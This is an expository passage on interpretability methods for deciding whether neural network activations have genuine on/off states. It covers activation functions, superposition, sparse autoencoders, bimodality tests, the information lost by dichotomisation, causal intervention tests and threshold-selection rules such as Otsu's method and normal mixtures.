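# Discovering on and off states in neural network activations by thresholding

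## Activations, features and thresholds

A neural network turns an input, such as a text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, through a long chain of additions and multiplications. The intermediate numbers can take any value within a range, but some look like switches because they stay close to zero for most inputs and rise well above it for a few. In thresholding, an analyst picks a value, counts numbers that reach it as "on" and lower numbers as "off", and works with the resulting ones and zeros. Statisticians and data miners thresholded continuous measurements long before anyone applied the method to neural networks. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, now use it to describe a network's activity in terms that a person can read.

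### Layers, activations and neurons

For a given input, each unit in a layer of a neural network produces one number, its activation, and together these numbers form the layer's activation vector. The word "activation" can mean either the number or the vector. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token has its own activation vector in every layer. A vector of 768 numbers is also a point in a 768-dimensional space, so researchers refer to "activation space" and "directions" in it.

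Most current language models are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. A transformer consists of stacked blocks. In each block an attention part moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers call it the feed-forward layer) then processes each token separately. In the original design the MLP layer computes

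max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

where x is the token's vector, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. The first linear map expands 512 numbers to 2,048. A simple nonlinear function, here max(0, ·), then acts on each of the 2,048 numbers by itself, and the second linear map brings them back to 512. The weights are the same for every token. The fourfold widening remains typical, according to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026).

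A neuron is one of those 2,048 numbers after the nonlinear function is applied. Suppose a neuron has input weights (2, −1) and a constant of 0.5. For a token with the vector (1, 2), the first map gives 2 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the neuron's activation is 0.5. For a token with the vector (1, 3), the first map gives −0.5, which the nonlinear function changes to 0. The second map multiplies the activation by the neuron's fixed output vector, say (0, 4). The neuron therefore adds (0, 2) to the layer's output for the first token and nothing for the second.

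### ReLU and GELU near zero

The function max(0, z) goes by the name of ReLU, for rectified linear unit. It passes a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one by zero. GPT-2 and many later models use a smoother function, the Gaussian error linear unit or GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined as

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. Far from zero the two functions almost coincide. Close to zero they differ:

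| Input z | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 |
| −0.75 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 |

Neurons that use ReLU or GELU can naturally be described as on or off, because each function has a flat stretch where almost nothing gets through and a straight stretch where almost everything does. Hendrycks and Gimpel recall that the earliest artificial neurons were binary threshold units, which smoother functions later replaced. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (Rossi, 2026) expresses ReLU and GELU exactly in terms of gates. ReLU is a gate with a fixed threshold at zero, while GELU is the average output of a gate whose threshold is drawn at random from a normal distribution centred at zero.

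The shape of an activation function is not enough to tell how a trained network uses it. Rossi trained a small image classifier with a close relative of GELU whose gate is fully closed below about −1.25, fully open above 1.25, and partly open in between. On average, 9.4% of the gate inputs fell in the closed range, 2.0% in the open range, and 88.6% in between. This is only weak evidence about language models, because it comes from one small vision model that did not use GELU itself. But it shows that neurons do not necessarily have two states just because their activation function has two flat or straight regimes.

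By contrast, Balogh (2026) argues in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* that individual neurons in GPT-2 Small are nearly binary for most tokens. GPT-2 Small is an early OpenAI language model that represents each token with 768 numbers and has 3,072 GELU neurons in each of its 12 MLP layers. Balogh counts a neuron as firing when its output exceeds 0.1. A GELU neuron reaches that output at an input of roughly 0.18, where the function passes only about 57% of its input. The threshold therefore falls on the slope of the function and can separate tokens whose activations are nearly equal.

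### Thresholds, binarisation and discretisation

A threshold, or cut, is a value that divides the range of a continuous variable in two. Binarising a variable means replacing each of its values with 1 if it reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not. Discretisation replaces a continuous variable with a limited number of intervals, and binarisation is the case with two. Monti and Cooper (2013), in *A Multivariate Discretization Method for Learning Bayesian Networks from Mixed Data*, describe the task as choosing how many values the new variable should have and where the thresholds between them should lie. They consider only the midpoints between neighbouring data points as candidate thresholds. If a neuron produced the activations 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1.9 and 2.1 on five tokens, the possible cuts would be 0.05, 0.15, 1.05 and 2.0, and most people would choose 1.05.

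Methods for choosing a threshold can be supervised or unsupervised. A supervised method uses labels and picks the threshold that preserves the most information about them. Given a list of which tokens are nouns, it would place a neuron's threshold where the ones and zeros best match the nouns. An unsupervised method uses only the activations. Alexandre et al. (2021), in *DI2*, list some of the common ones, including intervals of equal width, intervals that hold equal numbers of data points, and clustering. Unsupervised discretisation is harder, as Yang, Baratchi and van Leeuwen (2020) point out in *Unsupervised Discretization by Two-dimensional MDL-based Histogram*, because any discretisation with fewer intervals than data points loses information, and without a stated purpose there is no way to tell which losses matter. It is also the relevant case here, because labels can be used to test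 whether a neuron tracks a property the analyst already had in mind, but a network's on/off states, if it has any, may not correspond to any such property.

Discretisation methods also differ in whether they choose each variable's cuts independently (univariate) or take into account its relations to the other variables (multivariate). Monti and Cooper warn that discretisation can create spurious dependencies between variables, and that univariate methods are especially prone to this.

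Univariate methods can also miss real structure. Yang and colleagues give the example of a square split along its diagonal, with the data points spread evenly within each triangle but twice as densely in one as in the other. The diagonal is a sharp boundary, but the histogram of either variable alone slopes smoothly from one side of the square to the other, with no natural place for a cut. Looking at several variables at once can reveal such boundaries. However, with 1,000 data points and ten variables, there are 999 candidate cuts per variable and about 10³⁰ ways of combining one cut from each, so joint methods need some shortcut to avoid trying them all. Even when the cuts are chosen jointly, a method that draws only horizontal and vertical lines cannot follow a diagonal.

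### Features as directions

Diagonal directions matter because what a network represents need not line up with its neurons. A feature usually means a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, and the feature "this text is in French" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the feature is present with strength 2, it contributes (1.2, 1.6) to the activation vector. The dot product of this contribution with the direction is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2, which recovers the strength. When several features are present, their contributions add.

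In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah objects that this definition leaves out any property humans would fail to recognise. He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation can be decomposed. He also rejects the loosest definition, under which any function of the input is a feature, because "car or cat" would then be as much a feature as "car".

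In **superposition**, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a very small network to compress five features into two dimensions, which have room for only two perpendicular directions, and then recover them. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely present, it stored more of them, but this caused interference, the false signal that other active features add when one feature is read out.

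Superposition can make a threshold misclassify features. Suppose the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and a feature has strength 1 when present. If only feature 1 is present, its readout is 1, the readouts of its two neighbours are 0.31, and those of the other two are −0.81. A threshold of 0.5 classifies all five correctly. If features 1 and 3 are both present, they partly cancel each other and their readouts are only 0.19, while the readout of the absent feature 2, which lies between them, is 0.62. The same threshold then classifies feature 2 as on and features 1 and 3 as off. Superposition works only to the extent that such coincidences are rare. How often they make a threshold fail depends on the number of features, the number of dimensions and how many features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in toy networks, but they say it is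 unclear how much carries over to real ones.

**Polysemantic neurons** respond to several unrelated properties of the input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition would produce such neurons. For example, if the first coordinate of the pentagon passes through a ReLU, the resulting neuron's activation is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and 0 for features 3 and 4. With a threshold of 0.2, "on" means that feature 1, 2 or 5 is present.

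Polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also points out. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) notes that even if feature directions are perfectly perpendicular, neurons are still polysemantic when those directions do not line up with the neurons.

Bricken and colleagues give a further reason why a neuron may respond to unrelated properties. Suppose a network has one neuron that can only be on or off, and the input always has exactly one of four equally common properties, A to D. Each property calls for a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the average prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it is on for both A and B, the error falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training thus favours a neuron whose "on" state stands for two unrelated properties, even though it switches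 perfectly between on and off.

**Sparse autoencoders** (SAEs) are an attempt to extract features from neuron activations. An SAE is a separate network trained to reconstruct a layer's activation vectors from a large set of learned directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction belongs to a learned unit called a latent. The encoder computes the latents' strengths with a linear map and a ReLU, so that most are exactly zero on any given token. The decoder then sums the latents' directions, weighted by those strengths. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

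The SAE's penalty on the total strength of its latents can make it merge separate features. Suppose three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the vector to rebuild is (1, 1). The first two latents can rebuild it with strengths of 1 each, for a total of 2. The third can do it alone with a strength of 1.41, which gives a smaller penalty. If the network was representing two separate features that happened to occur together, the SAE has merged them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) lists this as a known fault of the method, along with the reverse, where one concept is scattered over several latents. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), reports that findings so far are negative on how many latents are justified and on whether their directions are the model's own. Latents are often easier to interpret than neurons, but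 they are still estimates of features, even in variants where they can only be 0 or 1.

### Why look for discrete states

Olah argues for breaking activations into parts by comparing neural networks to computer programs. Someone reverse-engineering a compiled program has the instructions and can watch the memory, but has no variable names. They can't understand a line such as y = x + 5 until they know what x and y stand for, so most of the work is dividing the memory into variables and finding out what each one holds. A network's weights correspond to the instructions, its activations to the memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable.

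Variables with two values are the easiest to handle because they can be listed, counted and combined into rules. Balogh binarised eight neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, which gives 256 possible patterns per token. One pattern, with neuron 2821 on and the other seven off, occurs mainly on words such as "the", "and" and "is". It is 41 times as frequent among tokens where the layer departs slightly from a linear map as among tokens where a linear map does nearly as well. Balogh writes it as a line of code: IF neuron 2821 AND NOT any of the other seven, THEN apply a correction for function words. The claim that the layer applies such a correction is Balogh's interpretation of the measured frequencies.

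The comparison with programs gives a reason to look for variables, but a weaker reason to expect them to be binary. Programs contain true-or-false flags, but they also contain counters, prices and coordinates, and binarising a price would produce ones and zeros even though the price itself is not binary. Monti and Cooper explicitly assume that each continuous variable is a noisy observation of an underlying discrete one. Their method looks for the discrete variables that best account for the data, but does not test that assumption.

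Suppose one neuron has activations of 0, 0.1, 1.9 and 2.0 on four tokens, and another has 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 on the same tokens. A threshold at 1 turns both into 0, 0, 1, 1. Because a threshold can be applied to any activations, the bits alone don't show that a neuron has on and off states. Showing that requires further conditions on the activations and on the network that produces them.

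## What makes a threshold a real on/off state

Calling a neuron "on" for a given token can mean any of four claims. The weakest is that the neuron's activation reached a threshold that an analyst chose. The strongest is that the activation affects the rest of the network only through whether it reached the threshold. The table defines all four for a neuron with activation x, a threshold c, and a bit b that is 1 if x ≥ c and 0 otherwise.

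| Claim | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | An analyst has replaced x with b | None needed, because it holds for any numbers |
| Distributional | The values of x come from two groups, and c separates them | Check whether a single group could produce the same data |
| Informational | b predicts a stated target as well as x does | Predict the target from each on new data |
| Causal | The network's output depends on x only through b | Overwrite x and check that the output changes only when b does |

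Each of the last three claims can fail where the others hold, so they need separate evidence.

### Two groups and two peaks

Under the distributional claim, x follows one distribution when the state is off and another when it is on, so its overall distribution is a mixture of the two. Such a mixture can easily have only one peak, so the common check of looking for two peaks in a histogram can miss it.

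Suppose both groups are equally common, each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, and their means are a distance d apart. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) gives a short proof that the mixture has two peaks only if d is greater than 2σ. A bell curve bends downwards, like a dome, within one standard deviation of its mean, and upwards, like a bowl, further out. At the midpoint between the means, which is d/2 from each, the mixture is level because the two curves mirror each other. If d/2 is greater than σ, both curves bend upwards there, so the midpoint is the bottom of a dip with a peak on either side. If d/2 is less than σ, both bend downwards, so the midpoint is a peak. It is the only peak, because any others would come in mirrored pairs and a mixture of two normal curves has at most two peaks. When d is exactly 2σ, there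 is still only one peak.

A threshold can distinguish two real groups even when the histogram has only one peak. Human height is an example, although textbooks use it to illustrate a distribution with two peaks. In the survey of young American adults that Schilling and colleagues use, men average 69.3 inches and women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75. The means are 5.2 inches apart, and two peaks would require a gap of about 6.1. Yet a threshold at 66.7 inches, halfway between the means, would correctly classify about 82% of people by sex if both sexes were equally common.

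The required distance grows when one group is rarer than the other:

| Share of the smaller group | Distance between means needed for two peaks |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0σ |
| 40% | 2.4σ |
| 30% | 2.7σ |
| 20% | 3.0σ |
| 10% | 3.3σ |
| 1% | 4.1σ |

The first three values come from Schilling and colleagues, and *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023) gives the fourth. The last two come from using the same condition to find the distance at which a dip first appears. They matter for neural networks because many neurons and features are active on only a small share of tokens. If a neuron is on for 1% of tokens, its activations could show one peak with a long tail even when the mean of the "on" group is four standard deviations above that of the "off" group.

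*Modal logic* (Durvasula, 2026) points out that more data cannot solve this problem, because the second peak is missing from the underlying distribution. A sample can also have two peaks without containing two groups. Schilling and colleagues reproduce a 1914 photograph of 175 students lined up by height, in which two peaks are visible even though all the students are men. In a more recent class, the men's self-reported heights have a spike at exactly six feet, apparently because shorter students rounded up.

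*The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* extends the 2σ condition to any number of dimensions, using a distance that accounts for the spread and correlation of the variables. Suppose four neurons reflect the same state, each neuron's on and off means differ by 1.2σ, and the neurons vary independently within each group. Each neuron's activations, taken alone, have a distribution with one peak. The distance between the on and off means across all four neurons is √(4 × 1.2²) = 2.4 standard deviations, so the four-dimensional distribution has two peaks if the groups are equally common.

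### Categories and dimensions in psychology

Psychologists have long debated similar questions, such as whether people with depression form a separate group or lie at one end of a continuum. In the 1960s the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues began to develop taxometric analysis to answer such questions from data. *Taxometric Analysis* (Ruscio and Wang, 2022) illustrates the distinction with dogs and cats, which differ in kind, and tall and short people, who differ in degree.

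Taxometric methods mostly look for groups in the relations between several measures of the same thing. In MAMBAC (mean above minus below a cut), for example, the analyst sorts the cases by one measure. At each of a series of cuts, the analyst then subtracts the average of a second measure below the cut from its average above.

For two neurons, A and B, the method would measure the difference in B's average between tokens above and below a cut on A. Suppose tokens fall into two equally common groups, B averages 0 in the off group and 2 in the on group, and A and B are unrelated within each group. A cut that separates the groups gives a difference of 2. A cut near the top of A's range has only "on" tokens above it and a nearly even mix below, where B averages about 1, so the difference falls to about 1. The difference therefore peaks at the boundary between the groups. If there are instead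 no groups, and A and B are two normal variables with correlation r, the difference is about 1.6r standard deviations of B for a cut in the middle of A's range and 2.4r for a cut two standard deviations out, so it is smaller in the middle than toward the ends.

A related method, MAXEIG, divides the cases into overlapping windows along one measure and calculates how strongly the other measures vary together within each window. If there are two groups, this association is strongest in windows that contain both, and otherwise it stays roughly constant across windows.

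Real data rarely produce such clean curves, and researchers used to judge them by eye. They now simulate two comparison datasets, one with groups and one with a continuum, that match the real data's sample size, distributions and correlations. The comparison curve fit index (CCFI) then measures which simulation the real data's curve is closer to, from 0 (the continuum) to 1 (the groups), with 0.5 the most ambiguous value. Ruscio and Wang also recommend relying on a result only if several methods agree.

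Most of the psychological traits that researchers have tested this way look continuous. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) examined 317 findings from 183 articles, and those favouring a continuum outnumbered those favouring categories by five to one. Studies that used the index were 4.88 times as likely to favour a continuum as studies that did not, which suggests that many of the earlier categories were spurious. The five-to-one ratio may not carry over to neural activations, but the history shows that researchers readily found categories before they compared their data with what a continuum would have produced.

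According to Ruscio and Wang, many small factors that add up also tend to produce a continuum, while a category requires one decisive cause, an interaction between causes, or a threshold. A neuron's input is a weighted sum of hundreds of numbers, so by this reasoning it should usually vary continuously, unless one term dominates the sum or an earlier layer has already produced a nearly on/off value.

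### What a bit preserves

The informational claim always concerns a particular target, such as the next token or the size of a layer's output. A simple case shows how much a bit can lose. Let x be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let y be a target that has correlation r with x and depends on it linearly. Cut x at its median, which is 0, and let s be +1 above the cut and −1 below it. (Using −1 in place of 0 makes no difference to correlations.) The product of s and x is then the absolute value of x, which averages

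√(2/π) ≈ 0.80

Since s and x both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this is also their correlation. The bit is related to y only through x, so its correlation with y is 0.80r. Squaring this shows that the bit explains 2/π, or about 64%, as much of y's variance as x does. If x explains 25% of the variance in y, the bit explains about 16%.

For a cut anywhere else, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, give the general factor h/√(pq), where h is the height of the normal curve at the cut and p and q are the shares of cases above and below it. The loss grows quickly as the cut moves away from the middle:

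| Share of cases above the cut | Correlation kept | Explained variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 64% |
| 16% | 66% | 44% |
| 2.3% | 36% | 13% |
| 1% | 27% | 7% |

Thresholding a bell-shaped activation so that it is on for only 1% of tokens discards over 90% of the variance it could explain in a linearly related target.

MacCallum and colleagues simulated a sample of 50 cases in which two variables had a statistically significant correlation of 0.30. Splitting one variable at its median reduced the correlation to 0.21, which was not significant, and splitting both reduced it to 0.06. A split also distorts comparisons between cases, because it treats two values just either side of the median as different, and a value just above the median as the same as one far above it.

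Thresholding can create false effects as well as hide real ones. In another of their examples, y depends on x₁ but not on x₂, and x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.5. A regression on the continuous variables correctly gives x₂ a coefficient of zero, but after both are split at their medians, x₂ has a statistically significant effect. The bit for x₁ loses some of the information in x₁, and the bit for x₂ recovers part of it because x₁ and x₂ are correlated. In this example, the false coefficient approaches about 0.10 as the sample grows, so more data would only make the effect look more certain. Neurons in a layer often have correlated activations, so an analyst who binarises them all could wrongly conclude that an irrelevant neuron matters.

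Some statisticians defend splitting continuous variables at a threshold. Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues (2015), in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties*, argue that median splits make results easier to explain, and that researchers can compensate for the lost information with larger samples. They accept that splits cause errors when predictors are correlated, but consider the best-known demonstration contrived because it had 16 cases and a predictor whose correlation with the outcome was 0.996. They conclude that a split is as good as the continuous variable in an experiment that combines one split variable with a randomly assigned treatment. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling* argues that, in medicine, thresholds fixed in advance can be more stable than a continuous model if a dataset contains very few outcome events.

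These defences give limited support to binarising neurons. An analyst can usually run a network on as many tokens as needed, so data are seldom scarce, but the neurons are still correlated. Larger samples make it easier to detect an effect and to estimate a weakened correlation precisely, but they don't restore the correlation's original strength.

A better justification, which MacCallum and colleagues themselves describe, is that the true variable has two values and the variation within each group is noise. Suppose x comes from two equally common groups four standard deviations apart, and the target is the group itself. The correlation with the target is 0.89 for x and 0.95 for the bit b, because the cut removes most of the noise. x still contains at least as much information as b, because b can be computed from x. The bit predicts better only when the method using x, such as a straight-line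 fit, cannot apply the threshold itself.

The same bits can also predict one target as well as continuous activations do, but another less well. For eight neurons in GPT-2 Small, Balogh found that the bits identified the quarter of tokens on which the layer was least linear with 79.2% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for continuous activations and 75% for always answering "no". But the bits explained only 22% of the variance in the size of the layer's output, while continuous activations explained 36%.

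### Whether the network uses only the bit

To test whether a neuron's on/off state has a causal role, an analyst has to change the activation and observe the effect. Prediction alone is not enough, because the neuron may carry information that later layers ignore.

One such test is two-level replacement. The analyst computes the neuron's average activation over the tokens where it is on and over those where it is off. The network then runs again with every "on" activation overwritten by the "on" average and every "off" activation by the "off" average. The bit survives, but all variation within each state disappears. The result needs a comparison, which mean ablation provides: here the analyst overwrites every activation with the overall average, so that the neuron carries no information at all. The score is

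(loss under mean ablation − loss under two-level replacement) / (loss under mean ablation − original loss)

where the loss is the network's prediction error. If the original loss is 3.20, mean ablation raises it to 3.30 and two-level replacement raises it to 3.22, the score is 0.08/0.10 = 0.8. A score of 1 means that two levels do as well as the original activations, and a score of 0 that they do no better than a constant.

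The score is unreliable when mean ablation barely affects the loss, because the denominator is then close to zero. This can happen even with neurons that look important. Balogh describes a neuron in GPT-2 Small whose firing closely tracks how much work its layer does, but setting it to zero changes perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by less than 0.1%. Replacing many neurons at once gives a larger denominator, but the score then describes the whole set rather than any one neuron.

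A high score is also weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose the network's output changes in proportion to x, and the loss rises with the square of any change in the output. The causal claim is then false, because the network uses the full range of x, but the score still equals the share of x's variance that lies between the two groups. For a bell curve cut at its middle, that share is again 2/π, so a completely graded neuron can score about 0.64. An analyst should compare any score with what a graded neuron with the same distribution would get.

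*Interchange interventions* are a stricter test. They are part of causal abstraction, where the analyst writes down a simple model with a few variables, matches each variable to a part of the network, and checks that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. In an interchange intervention, the analyst runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces the neuron's activation with the value it takes on another input, the source.

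Suppose the simple model has one bit, which is on if the subject is plural and determines whether the next word is "are" or "is". The base is "The keys to the cabinet", where the neuron is on with an activation of 1.4. If the source is "The dogs by the door", where the neuron is also on but has an activation of 3.1, the network should still predict "are" with the same confidence. If the source is "The key", where the neuron is off, the prediction should switch to "is". The causal claim is exactly true if the network matches the simple model for every pair of inputs. In practice, analysts can report the share of pairs that match.

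Two-level replacement never switches a neuron between on and off, so it cannot show whether switching the neuron off would have the predicted effect. It is also a more lenient test within each state, because a group's average is closer to most activations than another activation drawn from the same group. With the proportional output and squared loss assumed above, exchanging activations within a group adds twice as much error as replacing them with the average, which lowers the graded bell curve's score from 0.64 to 0.27. Both tests can produce combinations of activations that no real input would, and the network's response to those may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

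### Where the claims come apart

The table gives the two-level score for five artificial neurons. In the first three, the output is proportional to the activation. In the last two, the output is 1 if the activation passes a limit and 0 otherwise. For all five neurons, the loss is the squared change in the output.

| Activations | Cut | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | At the middle | Proportional | 0.64 |
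| Bell curve passed through a ReLU | At zero | Proportional | 0.47 |
| Two peaks, one for prose and one for code | Between the peaks | Proportional | 0.81 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 10 | At 6 | 1 above a limit of 6 | 1 |
| Two narrow peaks, at 1 and 3 | Between the peaks | 1 above a limit of 3.05 | 0 |

**The bell curve** satisfies only the operational claim. It has no groups, and the cut discards over a third of the variance the activation could explain in a linear target. It is a hard case because the correlation keeps 80% of its strength, which could easily pass for evidence of a switch if no one compared it with the correlation for the continuous activation.

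A ReLU neuron outputs zero for every negative input, so a histogram of its activations has a sharp spike at zero. If the inputs follow a bell curve centred on zero, half of the tokens fall in the spike. The spike looks like a clear off state, but any continuous input that is sometimes negative would produce it. To find out whether there are really two groups, the analyst has to look at the values before the ReLU.

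The spike has a causal meaning because all tokens in it have exactly the same activation, so later layers cannot distinguish between them through this neuron. The off state is therefore real, but the "on" activations still vary and their size still matters. The score also depends heavily on the cut. Moving it from zero, the seemingly natural place, to 0.7 standard deviations of the input raises the score from 0.47 to 0.74, but does not make the neuron any more like a switch.

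**The code-and-prose neuron** has two peaks because of the dataset. Suppose its activation rises with the density of punctuation and averages 0 on prose and 4 on code, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. If half of the dataset is prose and half is code, there are two clear peaks. They correspond to real groups of documents, but the neuron only responds in proportion to punctuation density, which differs between the groups. On prose alone, the neuron has one peak, and the same cut scores only 0.13.

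Taxometric analysis does not protect against this kind of error. In *Categories or dimensions?*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) simulated a continuous psychological trait and merged a sample of 1,000 people from the general population with another 1,000 from the top 1%. The merged sample had a median CCFI of 0.88, which strongly favours categories, while a single sample of 2,000 from the general population gave 0.47. Fitting mixtures of normal distributions to the merged sample led to the same false conclusion. The problem seems to affect published research too. Among analyses of autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and language disorders, 20 of the 31 with evident or suspected merging found categories, compared with 8 of the other 54.

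An analyst can check for the problem by adding inputs that lie between the two kinds, such as programming tutorials that mix sentences with code. If the neuron tracks punctuation, its activations will fill the gap between the peaks, but if it detects code, they should still switch between two levels as the text moves in and out of code.

**The evenly spread neuron** has a flat histogram, with no peak or gap to suggest a cut, but a network can still treat its activation x as a bit. Suppose two ReLU neurons in a later layer compute max(0, 100(x − 6)) and max(0, 100(x − 6) − 1), and the network subtracts the second from the first. The result is 0 for every x below 6 and 1 for every x above 6.01. If nothing else in the network uses x, the causal claim holds almost perfectly. An analyst could find the threshold at 6 by trying different cuts, since a cut at 5, the middle of the range, scores only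 0.75. The size of x could still help predict other things about the input, so the informational claim may be false for those targets.

**The neuron with two narrow peaks** has the opposite problem. Its activations cluster around 1 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each peak, and almost any method would place the threshold in the gap between them. But the later layers respond only to whether the activation exceeds 3.05, which about 31% of the activations in the upper peak do. With the threshold in the gap, two-level replacement sets every activation in the upper peak to 3, just below 3.05, so it does no better than mean ablation. A threshold at 3.05 would score 1.

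## Choosing a threshold from one variable

To test an on/off claim, an analyst first needs a candidate threshold. The simplest rules for choosing one use only a single neuron's activations. The rules are based on different assumptions about how the activations are distributed, so they can give different thresholds for the same data.

Suppose a GELU neuron produces 20 activations. Sixteen lie close to zero, at ±0.01, ±0.03 and so on up to ±0.15, and the other four are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Where a rule determines only which two neighbouring values the threshold falls between, the table gives their midpoint.

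| Rule | Cut | Tokens that are on |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 12 |
| Another fixed value, 0.1 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Top 5% of activations | 3.5 | 1 |
| Otsu's method | 1.5 | 3 |
| Two-component normal mixture | 0.31 | 4 |
| Description-length histogram | 0.14 | 5 |

Each of the six rules gives a different number of on tokens. Most people would probably choose the mixture's threshold, which separates the sixteen small values from the four large ones, but other rules would work better on other data.

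### Fixed values and top fractions

Zero is a natural threshold for a ReLU neuron, because all tokens that don't exceed it have exactly the same activation. *Unsupervised detection of semantic correlations in big data* (2024) uses it for an image classifier with ReLU units. The paper also binarises activations from the language models OPT and Pythia by their sign. Those activations average about zero in every layer, so the cut falls near the middle of their range rather than at the edge of an off state. This is acceptable for estimating how many independent bits a whole representation amounts to, which is what the paper does, but it isn't evidence that any one unit has two states. In the example above, a cut at zero counts half of the sixteen small activations as on. Balogh's threshold of 0.1 for GPT-2 Small avoids most of this noise but still counts three of them as on.

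The top-alpha rule sets the share of tokens that will be on instead of setting the threshold directly. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define the threshold as the value that a fraction α of all activations reach. With α = 0.05 and 20 tokens, only the largest activation counts as on. The rule depends only on the order of the activations, so doubling or squaring a ReLU neuron's activations does not change which tokens are on. It also gives every neuron the same number of "on" tokens, which makes neurons with very different scales easy to compare. The rule assumes that the state occurs on a fraction α of tokens, and we cannot check this from the activations.

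### Otsu's method

Nobuyuki Otsu published his method in 1979 to separate the dark and light parts of an image, such as ink and paper. For each possible cut c, it computes the variance between the two resulting groups, which *Fast OTSU Thresholding Using Bisection Method* (2025) writes as

w₀(c) · w₁(c) · (μ₀(c) − μ₁(c))²

where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of data points below and above the cut, and μ₀ and μ₁ are their means. The method chooses the cut that makes this largest. Since the total variance is fixed, the same cut minimises the variance within the groups, which is also what k-means clustering does when it looks for two clusters.

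In the example, a cut just below the activation of 1 gives a between-group variance of 0.8 × 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.00. A cut between 1 and 2 gives 1.10, one between 2 and 3 gives 1.00, and one between 3 and 4 gives 0.64. Otsu's method therefore chooses the cut between 1 and 2, which groups the activation of 1 with the small values even though it is more than six times as large as any of them. The four large activations are so spread out that moving the lowest one to the other group reduces the variance within the groups.

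Otsu's method works best when the two groups are similar in size and spread, and it can fail when one state is rare. Suppose a neuron is on for 1% of tokens and its activations in each state follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the means are less than about 9σ apart, Otsu's method puts the threshold inside the off group, because splitting that large group near its middle reduces the variance within groups more than separating the tiny on group does. The histogram has two peaks once the means are 4.1σ apart.

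Otsu's method also has a problem specific to neural networks, which is that it picks the cut at which a graded neuron looks most like a switch. If the neuron's output is proportional to its activation, the cut that maximises the variance between the groups also maximises the two-level replacement score. In the example, Otsu's cut gives a score of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for the cut that separates the small activations from the large ones. If an analyst chooses a cut this way and then reports a high score, the score is high partly because the cut was chosen to maximise it.

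### Normal mixtures

A mixture model allows the groups to differ in size and spread. It assumes that each activation comes from one of two normal distributions, and estimates the share, mean and standard deviation of each. The threshold is the point where the two curves cross after each is multiplied by its share. If the model is right, this threshold misclassifies the fewest tokens.

For the 20 activations, the fitted off group has a share of about 0.8, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.09. The on group has a share of about 0.2, a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.1. The curves cross at 0.31 and again at about −0.35, because the on group's wider curve is higher in both tails. The model would therefore classify a strongly negative activation as on. A GELU neuron cannot produce an activation that low, but other units can, and an analyst has to rule out the second crossing by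 hand.

Mixture models can also fail when one group has few members. Minimum-error thresholding, a fast approximation to fitting a mixture, tries every cut and fits one normal curve to each side. If a side contains only a few nearly equal values, its estimated spread is close to zero and the fit looks misleadingly good. Barron (2020), in *A Generalization of Otsu's Method and Minimum Error Thresholding*, corrects this by pulling both estimated spreads towards a preset value. This method is the same as minimum-error thresholding when there is no pull, and the same as Otsu's method when the pull is infinitely strong and the preset value is near zero.

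Barron gives a histogram with a clear gap that both older methods miss, but that the combined method finds when the pull is set between about 4 and 256. The combined method also matched or beat all competitors in a contest on separating ink from paper in images of handwritten documents. Settings for those images can be judged against a known right answer, but there is usually none for a neuron's hidden states, and two settings that give different cuts may look equally reasonable.

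### Description-length histograms

The rules so far always return one threshold, even if the data contain no groups or five. Histograms based on minimum description length choose the number of cuts as well as their positions. The principle is that the best histogram is the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting the description of the histogram itself. Kontkanen and Myllymäki (2007), in *MDL Histogram Density Estimation*, developed a version that minimises

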